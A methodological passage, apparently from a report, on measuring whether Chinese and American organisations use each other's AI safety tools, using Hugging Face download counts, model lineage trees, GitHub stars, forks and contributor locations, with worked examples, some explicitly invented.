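The error also makes the two directions of cross-border use hard to compare. Suppose 100 American organisations use Qwen3Guard and 100 Chinese organisations use Llama Guard, each making 20 requests a month. If 80% of the American requests and 20% of the Chinese requests reach Hugging Face, and it locates them all correctly, it would count 1,600 American requests and 400 Chinese ones. American use of the Chinese tool would appear four times as large as Chinese use of the American tool, even though the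 numbers of users are equal.

The size of the error changes over time, sometimes for purely technical reasons. According to pyVideoTrans, hf-mirror.com has become unstable and now limits requests per user. Suppose 40 of the 50 developers use hf-mirror.com as a relay, producing 4,000 Hugging Face downloads a month, and the other ten use ModelScope. If the new limits drive 30 of the 40 to ModelScope, the count drops to 1,000. A chart of these downloads would suggest that Chinese interest had fallen by three quarters, although the same 50 people still use the model every month.

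Software changes can have a similar effect. In the blog post about bugs, padeoe worried that Hugging Face had stopped promoting HF_ENDPOINT and might let support for it deteriorate. At the time, newer versions of Hugging Face's dataset library failed to load some datasets through the mirror. A fault like this could lead users to switch to another source within days of an update.

An undercount can still support a claim that some use exists. If Meta's access records showed that 40 Chinese companies had downloaded Llama Guard through approved accounts, and Meta had checked their identities, then at least 40 Chinese companies would have downloaded it, however many others got it from ModelScope. Zero downloads in the same records would be very weak evidence that Chinese companies don't use the model.

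## Following derivative models

A derivative model is one that somebody adapted from another model. Its Hugging Face page shows which account published it, whereas download counts don't identify users. If a company in Shanghai adapts Llama Guard and uploads the result to Hugging Face, its account appears on the page whether the company got the original from ModelScope, a mirror or Meta. The page often lists the original model too, so it can connect a user in one country with a tool from another.

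### How Hugging Face builds a model tree

Hugging Face shows a model's declared parents and derivatives in a display called the model tree. The information comes from the publisher, who writes it into the model card, the text file behind a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field base_model takes the name of one parent or a list of several. A company that had adapted an imaginary American guard model might write:

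```
base_model: us-maker/guard-8b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The second line is optional. If the publisher leaves it out, Hugging Face infers which of four relations applies.

| Relation | What the publisher did |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tune | Trained the parent further, which changes its weights |
| Adapter | Trained a small add-on that runs together with the unchanged parent |
| Quantization | Stored the parent's weights less precisely, so that they need less memory |
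| Merge | Combined the weights of two or more models |

The new model then carries a tag such as base_model:finetune:us-maker/guard-8b. Anyone can search for that tag to find models fine-tuned from the guard model, and then search for models derived from those.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used such tags to draw family trees from the metadata of 1.86 million models. One example is IBM's language model granite-3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were direct children (five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations). The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes.

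| Rule | Derivatives of granite-3.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Every descendant | 146 |
| Direct children | 18 |
| Direct children, without quantized copies | 5 |

All three figures are correct, so a derivative count means little without the rule used to produce it. Direct children are usually better evidence of uptake than later generations, because someone who builds on a fourth-generation model may have chosen it for what another developer added, without caring that IBM made the original.

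### Parents that publishers omit or get wrong

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that declaring a model's parent is voluntary and that Hugging Face has no way of verifying the declaration. Mistakes also tend to last. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker) explains that ordinary software needs a correct list of its components to install properly, whereas a model still runs if its card names the wrong parent.

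Most models have no known parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used metadata collected on 3 February 2026 for 2,556,240 models and found a parent for 750,495 of them, or 29%. The other 71% include models trained from scratch and derivatives whose publishers didn't label them as such, and the metadata doesn't show which are which.

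Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a card. Models in a family tree almost always had one, partly because publishers use the card to declare a model's parent. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with wording that shows software generated it. Even when a derivative names its parent, its page may therefore contain little information about who made it or why.

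Well-known developers also omit parent models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small Qwen model on answers from its own R1 model. In March 2025 the distilled model had over two million downloads and no declared base model, although its name includes "Qwen".

Some companies may prefer not to declare that their model is built on a foreign one. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models in their papers, while American patents hardly mention them. They attribute the difference to legal review, compliance rules and strategic decisions about disclosure. A company with the same concerns could leave base_model empty. Some of the difference between papers and patents may be due to delay, since patent applications usually become public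 18 months after filing and Chinese models became popular only recently.

Stalnaker's study of 760,460 models from July 2024 shows what else goes wrong:

| Problem | Cases | Effect on a tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's name given without its owner | 16,477 | The link may lead to the wrong model |
| Parent that Stalnaker couldn't trace | 2,501 | The link is lost |
| Model listed as its own parent | 675 | The tree contains a loop |
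| Model renamed | 596 | Old links work only if Hugging Face redirects them |
| Same parent listed more than once | 310 | A careless program counts the derivative twice |

Model names aren't unique, so a name without its owner can be ambiguous. A developer who writes "roberta-base" probably means the popular model from Facebook's researchers, but 39 other models had the same name.

The untraceable parents had 1,371 different names. Some were probably typing errors, and others belonged to models that their owners had deleted or made private. Derivatives disappear in the same way. If a Chinese company deletes its fine-tune of Llama Guard, the model tree no longer shows it, so anyone who relies on a derivative as evidence should save a dated copy of its page.

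A model with several parents causes a different problem. Wei and colleagues' data list NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of models that include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's SigLIP 2, which processes images. These two have different designs, so NVIDIA can't have averaged their weights. It connected an image model to a language model, and the "merge" label probably appears because several parents are listed. The link to Qwen is still good evidence that an American company used a Chinese model, but a rule that follows only the first listed parent, such as the one Longpre and colleagues used, would miss it whenever Google's model came first.

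### Many derivatives from a few accounts

One person can produce many derivatives. The longest chain Stalnaker found has 40 models. It starts with a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and a single account, Citaman, published the other 39, with names running from "39-layer" down to "1-layer". Stalnaker suggests that each may be an improved version of the one before, but judging by the names, it looks more like one person removed a layer at a time. Counting descendants would give Cohere 39 derivatives for this experiment, even though they all came from one account.

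Quantized copies multiply even faster because software can make them without training. When Alibaba published QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025, three outside accounts uploaded GGUF copies the same day. Two of the copies appeared within a second of each other, which suggests that one script made both. Such copies are useful to people with less powerful computers, but they don't show that three organisations adopted the model.

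The accounts that make these copies can also become parents. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives. Unsloth, an American start-up, publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other companies' models. A developer who starts from one of these copies may name Unsloth as the parent. In August 2026, the account runanywhere published a version of Qwen3.8-27B for mobile chips and gave Unsloth's copy as its base. A search for direct children of Alibaba's model would miss this version.

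This can reverse the apparent direction of cross-border use. If a developer in Beijing fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Chinese guard model, the tree links a Chinese user to an American account, even though the original tool is also Chinese. Anyone counting by country has to look one step further up the tree when the parent is a repackaged copy.

Spam is another source of derivatives. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter. They also date Qwen's lead as a base for new models from that month, so the lead may have started later than their chart suggests. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* puts Qwen first in derivatives by mid-2025.

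### Recovering a missing parent

Researchers can sometimes find a parent that the publisher didn't declare. Wei and colleagues looked first at the tags and then at other metadata, including the configuration file that comes with many adapters. The software that trains an adapter normally writes the parent's name into this file, because the adapter can't run without its parent. Parents of adapters are therefore easier to recover than parents of full fine-tunes, which may be one reason Wei and colleagues found more adapters (270,177) than fine-tunes (243,502).

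Searching by name misses some derivative models. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama 3". Of the 3,335 models that Stalnaker found under this licence, 72.6% had "llama" anywhere in their name and another 11.5% had only "l3". A search for names containing either term would find 84% of them, along with unrelated models whose names contain "l3". It would probably work less well for models whose publishers had dropped the licence as well as the name.

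The licence is a clue to a model's origin, since a model under Meta's licence probably comes from one of Meta's models. But Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 pairs of models, often to a more permissive one.

The weights provide stronger evidence. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, while models trained separately from scratch have very different weights. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, which measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models and links those that are close. It uses the shape of the models' weight distributions to determine which of the two is the parent, then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance.

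Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether one particular model comes from another. They construct a third model with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

Here θ_P are the supposed parent's weights, θ_C are the child's, and θ₀ are the parent's weights before its own training. The third model represents what changed during fine-tuning. If the claimed parentage is true, the parent's behaviour on a set of test inputs should match a combination of the child's and the third model's. The method is meant for disputes, such as when a company suspects that somebody has copied its model or falsely claims to have made the model it was built from. It requires θ₀, which outsiders often don't have, so testing a suspected copy of Llama Guard this way might require Meta's help.

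Ogawa and colleagues' own method doesn't need the weights. It needs only log-likelihoods, scores that show how probable a model finds a given text. Fine-tuning raises the score for the training examples, and later generations tend to keep the gain. Suppose that somebody trains guard model G on examples of Chinese insults to make A, and somebody else trains A on medical questions to make B. The average scores might be:

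| Model | Insults | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| A | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.6 |

Only the insult score rises from G to A, and only the medical score rises from A to B. Both rise from G to B, which suggests that two rounds of training separate them. The most likely order is therefore G, A, B.

With the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time. In a tree of seven models, each model has six possible parents, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. At 74%, the method would get four or five of the tree's six links right.

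But the researchers built these 25 trees themselves from three base models and seven tasks, with the same training settings throughout. The method also requires the investigator to have every model in the tree and a list of all the tasks. Public uploads rarely meet those conditions, so 74% is probably too optimistic for Hugging Face.

Guard models are especially hard to trace because many are themselves fine-tunes. Llama Guard 3 was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, so its weights resemble those of thousands of chatbots fine-tuned from the same model. To show that a Chinese model was derived from Llama Guard 3, an investigator has to show that its weights are closer to those of Llama Guard 3 than to those of Llama 3.1.

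False matches would also be a problem in a search of the whole site. A test that wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand would produce about 2,500 false matches across 2.5 million models, probably far more than the number of real derivatives of any guard model. Lineage tests are more useful for checking a few suspected cases.

### How many derivatives Qwen has

In its spring 2026 post, Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it includes every model that tags Qwen. The higher figure may include derivatives with no declared parent, because Hugging Face also tags models by their architecture. The DeepSeek model above has such a tag. But a developer can use Qwen's architecture and train the weights from scratch, so some of the roughly 87,000 extra models may not be derivatives.

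Later counts are higher. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, and Fortune cites an Alibaba statement that puts the total above 300,000. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, contrasts that total with the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which implies that the rest are on other platforms. A model published on both Hugging Face and ModelScope would then be counted twice, unless Alibaba removed duplicates.

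| Count | What it includes | Qwen derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, spring post | Derivatives of the Qwen family | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, spring post | Every model that tags Qwen | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, summer report | "Qwen-based models" on Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | Apparently several platforms | Over 300,000 |

The date matters as well as the rule. According to the summer report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, growing from 113,000 to 151,448 would take

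38,448 / 210 ≈ 183 days to 38,448 / 180 ≈ 214 days.

Counting back from the end of July gives a date between late December and late January, so the figure in the March post was probably about two months old when the post appeared, unless Hugging Face changed its rule in between.

The type of derivative can change who comes first. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, sorts derivatives by relation and by the account that published the parent. Meta has two accounts in the table, "meta" and "facebook", which are added together here:

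| Maker of the parent | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantizations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |

Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined, as Hugging Face also reports, but fewer fine-tunes than either company's. Seven in ten of Alibaba's derivatives are adapters. These are still worth considering, since an adapter can take as much thought as a fine-tune and often does the same job with less compute. Many of the fine-tunes of Google's and Meta's models probably come from older models that people fine-tuned before adapters became common.

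The table also has flaws. It lists no merges for any source. Unsloth isn't among its 20 largest sources, although the summer report ranks it third, so the table and the report must treat repackaged models differently.

Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule. They count a derivative only if its declared parent is on their list of about 1,500 models, it has more than five lifetime downloads, and it isn't a copy made for running locally, such as a GGUF or MLX version (MLX is a format for Apple computers). This removes many repackaged copies and abandoned experiments, but also later generations whose parent isn't on the list. At most 18 of granite-3.1's 146 derivatives would count as children of IBM's model. The rule suits a comparison of major model families, but a specialised fine-tune of a guard model might never reach six downloads, even if the company that made it uses it every day.

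### Which uses of a safety tool leave a link

Developers have less reason to adapt a safety tool than to adapt a chatbot. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most-downloaded model on Hugging Face was a classifier that detects explicit images, while the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. People customise a generator to get a particular style, but they can use a working filter unchanged.

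Here is what a Chinese developer's use of an American guard model would add to its tree:

| What the developer does | Link in the model tree |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tunes the guard model, publishes the result and declares the parent | Yes |
| Does the same but leaves base_model empty | No |
| Fine-tunes it and keeps the result private | No |
| Runs it unchanged to filter a chatbot's messages | No |
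| Uses it as a judge to score answers in a paper | No |
| Labels a million messages with it and trains a new model on the labels | No |

In the last case, the American tool has shaped everything the new model learned, but the new model contains none of its weights. Stalnaker found no standard way to declare this kind of training on Hugging Face, and the four current relations don't cover it either. In 1,416 cases, Stalnaker found a model listed in the field for training datasets. Publishers may have put it there to show that they trained on its outputs, or they may have filled in the wrong field.

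Model cards can also record the use of test datasets, which aren't part of the model tree. One field lists the datasets used in training, and Hugging Face lets people search by it. Another records evaluation results and the name of the test. If a Chinese developer enters a HarmBench score there, the entry is evidence that somebody ran the test on that model. Both fields are voluntary, and many entries in the training field are unusable. Stalnaker couldn't match 34,159 declared datasets to anything public on Hugging Face.

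A count of cross-border use of safety tools should also exclude links to a company's general models. If an American start-up builds a guard model from an ordinary Qwen chatbot, it has used Chinese weights but not a Chinese safety tool. Similarly, Fudan University's Llama Scope is an interpretability tool that helps researchers examine a Llama model, so a link from it to Llama would show that Chinese researchers study an American model with a tool they made themselves.

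### A tree with twelve derivatives

Suppose an American guard model has twelve declared children, and the question is whether anyone in China uses it. All of this is invented:

| Derivative | Relation | Uploader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | Quantization | Five accounts that each convert hundreds of models |
| 6 | Quantization for a Chinese AI chip | A chip maker in Shenzhen |
| 7 | Fine-tune | A university laboratory in Beijing, with a link to its paper |
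| 8 | Fine-tune | A software company in Hangzhou |
| 9 | Adapter | The same company in Hangzhou |
| 10 | Adapter | A personal account with a page in Chinese and no location |
| 11 | Fine-tune | A start-up in Boston |
| 12 | Merge | An anonymous account with an empty page |

Removing the quantized copies leaves six derivatives. Three of them (7, 8 and 9) come from China, but two of those have the same uploader, so the three represent two organisations. Another comes from the start-up in Boston, which is in the same country as the original model's maker. Derivatives 10 and 12 have no known country. A page in Chinese suggests that the uploader speaks Chinese, but a Chinese speaker could live in Singapore or California.

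Three of the twelve derivatives, from two organisations, show use in China. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the guard model's users are Chinese, because organisations that publish derivatives aren't a random sample of users.

Removing every quantized copy also removes the one made by the Shenzhen chip maker. The company prepared the guard model for its own hardware and probably ran it at least once to check that it worked, which makes it a third Chinese organisation that tried the tool. Excluding quantizations makes sense in a study of 100,000 derivatives, but a researcher with only twelve can easily read each model's page. Lambert and Brand's download minimum could also exclude the Beijing laboratory.

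The next step is to check the declared parents. A real fine-tune normally has the same number and size of layers as its parent, which anyone can compare in the two config.json files. Comparing the weights takes longer but would expose a publisher who named a famous parent just to attract attention.

The remaining evidence also indicates the kind of use. The laboratory's paper documents use in research. If the Hangzhou company's page describes a filter for customer-service messages, the company has used the American tool to develop one of its own. The page wouldn't prove that the filter ever reached a customer or that the company still uses it.

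Even so, the fine-tunes by the two named organisations are stronger evidence of Chinese use than any public download count. One test server in Virginia could produce a count of 5,000. To make a fine-tune, somebody has to obtain the weights, prepare training data and run the training, and other people can examine the resulting model and ask the organisation about it.

An empty tree, by contrast, is almost no evidence that Chinese organisations don't use the tool. Suppose 20 of them have fine-tuned the guard model. If each has a 10% chance of publishing its version, and half of those who publish declare the parent, each has a 5% chance of appearing in the tree. The chance that none of them appears is

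(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Even if 20 Chinese organisations adapted the model, its tree would contain no Chinese derivatives more than a third of the time. Another 500 could be running the model unchanged, and none would appear in the tree.

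## Reading GitHub stars, forks and contributions

Model trees cover only models. Evaluation and interpretability libraries such as garak and NNsight are code, and their developers mostly work on GitHub. Most of what GitHub shows about a library's users comes with an account name, so a researcher can check the account's page for an employer or a city. But many accounts list neither, and stars and forks, the figures people quote most often, take users the least effort to produce.

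### What each figure records

| Figure | What it records | Who can see it | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | An account bookmarked the repository | Everyone | Until the account removes the star or disappears |
| Fork | An account made a linked copy on GitHub | Everyone | Until the owner deletes the copy |
| Clone | A machine downloaded the whole repository | People with push access, which is permission to change the code | 14 days |
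| Dependent repository | Another project's files list the library as a component | Everyone, if that project is public | As long as the files list it |
| Contribution | Someone proposed or made a change to the code | Everyone | Normally for as long as the repository exists |

The number of clones is GitHub's closest measure of use, but only people with push access to a repository can see it, and only for the past 14 days (GitHub, *Viewing traffic to a repository*). It includes full clones but not fetches, which update an existing clone. A Shanghai laboratory that cloned garak in January and has fetched every new version since would add one clone in January and none afterwards. Installing garak from PyPI doesn't add to the count.

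GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository traffic* describes how programs can collect the same clone counts by day or week. A maintainer who wants a longer history has to save the figures at least every two weeks. The traffic page doesn't break visitors down by country, but it lists the sites that sent them. If a Chinese programming forum appeared there, the maintainer would know that people had followed a link from it.

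Counts of forks and dependent repositories leave out private work. A company can make a private version of a library by copying the code into a new repository, which GitHub doesn't count as a fork. Outsiders also can't see when the company's private software lists the library as a dependency.

A star takes one click, and the person who gives it may never run the code. Stars also depend on language. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (2026), a study of open-source repositories, found that repositories written mainly in languages other than English had the fewest stars at every project size. A Chinese safety library with instructions only in Chinese could therefore have far fewer stars than garak but just as many users.

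### Bought stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, on their own websites and on shopping platforms such as Taobao. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub events from July 2019 to December 2024.

One sign of fake stars that StarScout looks for is an account that stars a single repository, takes at most one other action in that repository on the same day, and is never active again. Some real people also behave this way, so StarScout counts these accounts only when at least 50 of them starred the same repository.

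The other pattern is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where each repository got at least 25 stars from the group within a 30-day period. If a merchant with 60 accounts sells 50 stars to each of 12 customers and delivers each order within a week, the accounts fit this pattern, however realistic they look.

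StarScout found six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories probably hadn't bought any, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look genuine. He and colleagues therefore kept a repository only if it met both of these conditions:

- in at least one month, it got more than 50 suspected stars, and they made up more than half of that month's stars
- suspected stars made up more than 10% of its all-time total

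That left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected stars from about 301,000 accounts.

To test how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues used a known malware campaign with 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. False alarms are harder to measure because nobody outside the trade can look up whether a star was bought. As an indirect check, they found that 90.4% of the flagged repositories had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.0% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57.1% and 3.5%.

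Both checks mostly test whether StarScout can find malware. Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which GitHub has reason to remove whether or not they bought stars. The evidence is weaker for flagged AI libraries that are still online. Among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues classified, 16.6% were AI projects, many of them code for academic papers or start-up products. Only spam and phishing had a larger share, at 22.6%.

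StarScout can also miss a small purchase of stars for a popular project. A library with 2,000 stars could have 200 bought ones without exceeding the 10% limit. If the merchant's accounts all gave Shanghai as their location, those 200 stars would appear to come from 200 users in China.

About 7.5% of the accounts in suspected campaigns divided nearly all their activity between starring and forking, and He and colleagues believe that some merchants sell forks as well as stars.

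### What happens to a fork

A developer who wants to change someone else's library usually forks it, edits the fork and sends a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the change. Other people fork a library to keep a backup. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined forks of abandoned projects. The projects had a median of 400 forks each, but even the most popular fork of each project usually had few stars, and hardly any carried on the project's development.

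Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, collected 5,801,648 forks of 2,000 popular repositories and looked for those under independent development. To qualify, a fork needed a new commit (a saved change) within the past year, at least ten stars, and at least 100 commits that didn't come from the original. Only 3,820 forks, or about one in 1,500, met all three criteria.

People may have changed the other forks too. A company's fork with 99 commits of its own would fail the test, and so would one with 500 commits and no stars. Zhu and colleagues describe the vast majority of forks as temporary or inactive, but they don't report how many were never changed.

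Anyone can find that number for a particular library, because GitHub can compare each fork with the original and show how many commits it has added. The comparison should cover every branch (a separate line of work within a repository), because developers often put a change on a new branch and leave the main one untouched.

Developers send little of their work back to the original project, even from active forks. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6.92% of the commits in their 3,820 forks appeared in a pull request, although maintainers accepted 90% of the pull requests they received. If a Chinese company made 200 commits to its fork of garak, we would expect about 14 to appear in pull requests. This rate may not apply to ordinary forks, since the study excluded those that developers make only to send a pull request.

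### Working out an account's country

GitHub has its users' IP addresses but publishes only national totals based on them, such as those in its Innovation Graph, so researchers have to infer an account's country from what its owner has made public.

Researchers usually start with the location on an account's profile, an optional field where people can write anything. Wachs, Schueller and colleagues (2021), in *The Geography of Open Source Software*, tried to locate 1,124,874 accounts that had made at least 100 commits in 2019 and 2020. They found a country for 502,415 accounts (45%) from profiles, and used linked Twitter accounts and email addresses to raise the total to 587,852 (52%). Of the accounts they could place, 24.6% were in the United States and 5.8% in China.

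People who only star a repository may be no easier to locate. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on software downloads, about half of 20 genuine users who gave stars listed a location and 40% listed a company. The sample is very small, but these are the kind of accounts that make up a star count.

Software can also assign locations to the wrong country. Dandamudi, Adaji and Rodríguez-Pérez (2025) used a program to identify the countries of contributors to the programming language Rust from their profile locations in *Reflection on Code Contributor Demographics and Collaboration Patterns in the Rust Community*. When they checked the results by hand, about a third were inconsistent. The program had assigned both "Earth" and "UK" to the United States. Errors like these would exaggerate American use of any library, so someone should read the locations before counting them.

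The national totals seem more reliable than this suggests. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of users who say they are in each country closely matches the number based on IP addresses. But individual errors can cancel out in these totals, and a VPN could put a Chinese developer in the wrong country in the IP data.

Researchers can use a contributor's employer to fill in a missing location, and some projects publish papers that name employers. *pymatgen* (George, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on the materials-science library of that name, gives an affiliation, usually with a country, for nearly all of its more than 100 authors. A researcher could match those names to GitHub accounts that list no location. If the accounts still without a location made only a few of the changes, missing locations would affect a count of changes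 much less than a count of contributors.

Every commit also contains an email address, a time and the offset of the author's clock from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). An address ending in .cn points to China, but Americans rarely use .us (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022, *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*). A count based on country endings would find Chinese developers more easily than American ones.

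A commit's UTC offset is unusually helpful for telling China from the mainland United States, because China is at +08:00 all year and the mainland United States ranges from −04:00 to −08:00. It can't separate China from Singapore or Taiwan, or the United States from Canada. Many computers are also set to UTC, and 22% of commits from the 2020s show an offset of zero.

Rossi and Zacchiroli assigned commits to regions by combining the time difference with the author's name, which can produce large errors. For commits with a time difference of zero to three hours, this method assigned 22.7% to Africa, while a method based on email addresses assigned only 2.7%. They suspect that their method misclassified Europeans as Africans because many Africans have European names. A Chinese name or a bug report in Chinese would be similarly weak evidence that somebody lives in China.

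The hour of an event is even weaker evidence of a user's country. Jin and colleagues used it to divide forks of AI repositories between China and the United States, assigning forks made in hours 0 to 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. This gives China 18 of the 24 hours, so if forks arrived evenly around the clock, the rule would count 75% of them as Chinese even if none came from China. GitHub records events in UTC, so unless Jin and colleagues converted the times, a fork made at noon in London or at 10 a.m. in New York counts as Chinese.

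This rule can't support their conclusions that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively and that adoption of the tracked models ended up substantially higher in China than in the United States. Their analysis of American export controls is somewhat more reliable because it compares changes over time. Around these policy events, weekly forks per AI repository rose by 0.143 in the "Chinese" hours and by 0.012 in the "American" ones. A constant error would cancel out of that comparison, but a rise in forks from India or Europe would still look like a rise in Chinese forks.

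### What missing locations do to a comparison

Missing locations would do little harm if Americans and Chinese left them out equally often. Let g be the share of a country's accounts that researchers can place. Then

true ratio = observed ratio × g(China) / g(United States).

In the data from Wachs and colleagues, the observed ratio of American to Chinese developers is 24.6 / 5.8 ≈ 4.2. If they could identify the country of 60% of the American developers but only 30% of the Chinese developers, the true ratio would be 4.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. Nobody can calculate these two shares from GitHub data, because the country of accounts without a location is unknown.

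Chinese accounts may be missed more often. China blocks Twitter, so linked Twitter accounts probably help locate fewer developers there, and mistakes like those with "Earth" add only to the American total. Country endings in email addresses have the opposite effect.

In the Rust study, China was nearly absent among the top contributors, although it accounted for 6% of respondents to the Rust community's survey. It is hard to tell whether few Chinese users contribute much code or whether those who do leave their profiles blank. Daniotti and colleagues add that figures for China may be distorted because programmers there also use Gitee.

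### Which signals count for more

For a claim that organisations in a country use a library, the signals rank roughly in this order:

1. **An accepted contribution from a named organisation, or a dependency in its code.** A developer who adds a feature has normally run the library, and the maintainers have reviewed the result. A dependency means that the organisation's own software expects the library to be there. Corrected spelling and abandoned projects deserve much less weight.
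2. **A fork with changes of its own, or a detailed bug report.** Either one suggests that somebody tried the library, even if they gave up a week later.
3. **An unchanged fork.** Somebody wanted a copy, possibly just as a backup.
4. **A star.** Somebody noticed the library.

A signal doesn't rank higher on this list just because its count is large. For example, a hundred stars from accounts in Beijing are weaker evidence of use than one Beijing company whose current code depends on the library.

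### Inspect as an example

Inspect is a library for testing language models, including agents that use tools and run code. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* names the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom as its author, so both American and Chinese use of it crosses a border. Two sites that index open-source projects, Ecosyste.ms and Good First Issue, have recorded its public counts:

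| Date | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2024 | 596 | 108 | 18 |
| 29 August 2025 | 1,281 | 286 | 22 |
| 7 June 2026 or later | 2,170 | 550 | 25 |

Inspect's forks grew about fivefold and its stars less than fourfold, which could mean that a growing share of the people who notice it want to work on it. Inspect Evals, a related repository of ready-made tests, had 307 stars and 208 forks in December 2025, according to Good First Issue. That is 68 forks per 100 stars, probably because people who want to add a test usually have to fork the repository first. A high ratio of forks to stars may therefore reflect how a project takes in contributions more than how many people use it.

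None of these counts shows a country. To find one, a researcher would list the 550 forks, remove the unchanged ones and try to place the remaining accounts, then do the same for bug reports, accepted contributions and dependent repositories. The results might look like this. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| | Total | United States | China | Elsewhere | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
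| Accounts with changed forks | 80 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Accounts that reported bugs | 300 | 75 | 12 | 93 | 120 |
| Accounts with accepted contributions | 120 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 30 |
| Owners of dependent repositories | 60 | 22 | 3 | 20 | 15 |

Because some accounts' countries are unknown, between 5 and 35 of the accounts with changed forks could be Chinese and between 20 and 50 could be American, so this row doesn't show which country has more. The row for accepted contributions shows more American contributors than Chinese ones. Even if all 30 contributors whose country is unknown were Chinese, there would be 34 Chinese contributors, fewer than the 40 known Americans.

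The time zones recorded in commits can narrow the range further. If the commits of 18 of the 30 unknown contributors regularly show American time zones, those 18 are probably not in China. That would leave at most 12 more Chinese contributors, for a range of 4 to 16.

The researcher would then read the Chinese entries one by one. Suppose two of the four contributors work at the same Beijing laboratory, one works at a company in Shenzhen, and one is a student who corrected a spelling mistake. The three dependent repositories belong to the Beijing laboratory, a company in Hangzhou and a university in Shanghai. If the researcher leaves out the student and counts the laboratory once, there are four named Chinese organisations.

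The entries also show what these organisations did. If the Shenzhen company's contribution lets Inspect test the company's chatbot, somebody there has probably used Inspect on it. If the Hangzhou company's repository runs Inspect before every release of its model, the library is part of how the company develops that model. The 2,170 stars couldn't have shown either of these things, even if every account had listed its country.

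## Assessing a claim from start to finish

As in the Inspect example, a researcher can start from public counts of a guard model and work towards named organisations. The two claims to test here are "Chinese developers use Llama Guard" and "American developers use Qwen3Guard". Both go through the same steps:

1. Decide which degree of uptake the claim asserts.
2. Record every relevant counter with its date.
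3. Correct what the data allow.
4. Identify users where possible.
5. Look for direct evidence, in which an organisation names the tool.
6. Word the conclusion so that it goes no further than the evidence.

### Making the claims precise

"Chinese developers use Llama Guard" is true if two students in Shanghai once ran the model, but many readers will take it to mean that Chinese companies filter their chatbots with it. A precise version gives the model, the degree of uptake, the period and the smallest number of organisations that would make it true. Here are two:

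- In 2025, at least one organisation with its headquarters in China used Llama Guard 3 or 4 in published research.
- In June 2026, at least one such organisation was filtering its customers' messages with Llama Guard.

The same two versions apply to American organisations and Qwen3Guard. People usually phrase either claim with the plural "developers", which means at least two organisations, so a single company's paper can't prove it.

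The version of the tool that the claim is about also matters. In its launch post, Qwen recommends the generative version of Qwen3Guard for labelling and filtering datasets, and as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its answers. It recommends the streaming version for live services. An American lab could use the generative version to develop a model without ever running it in a product, so anyone asking about live filters should also record the counts for the streaming models.

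### The counters and their dates

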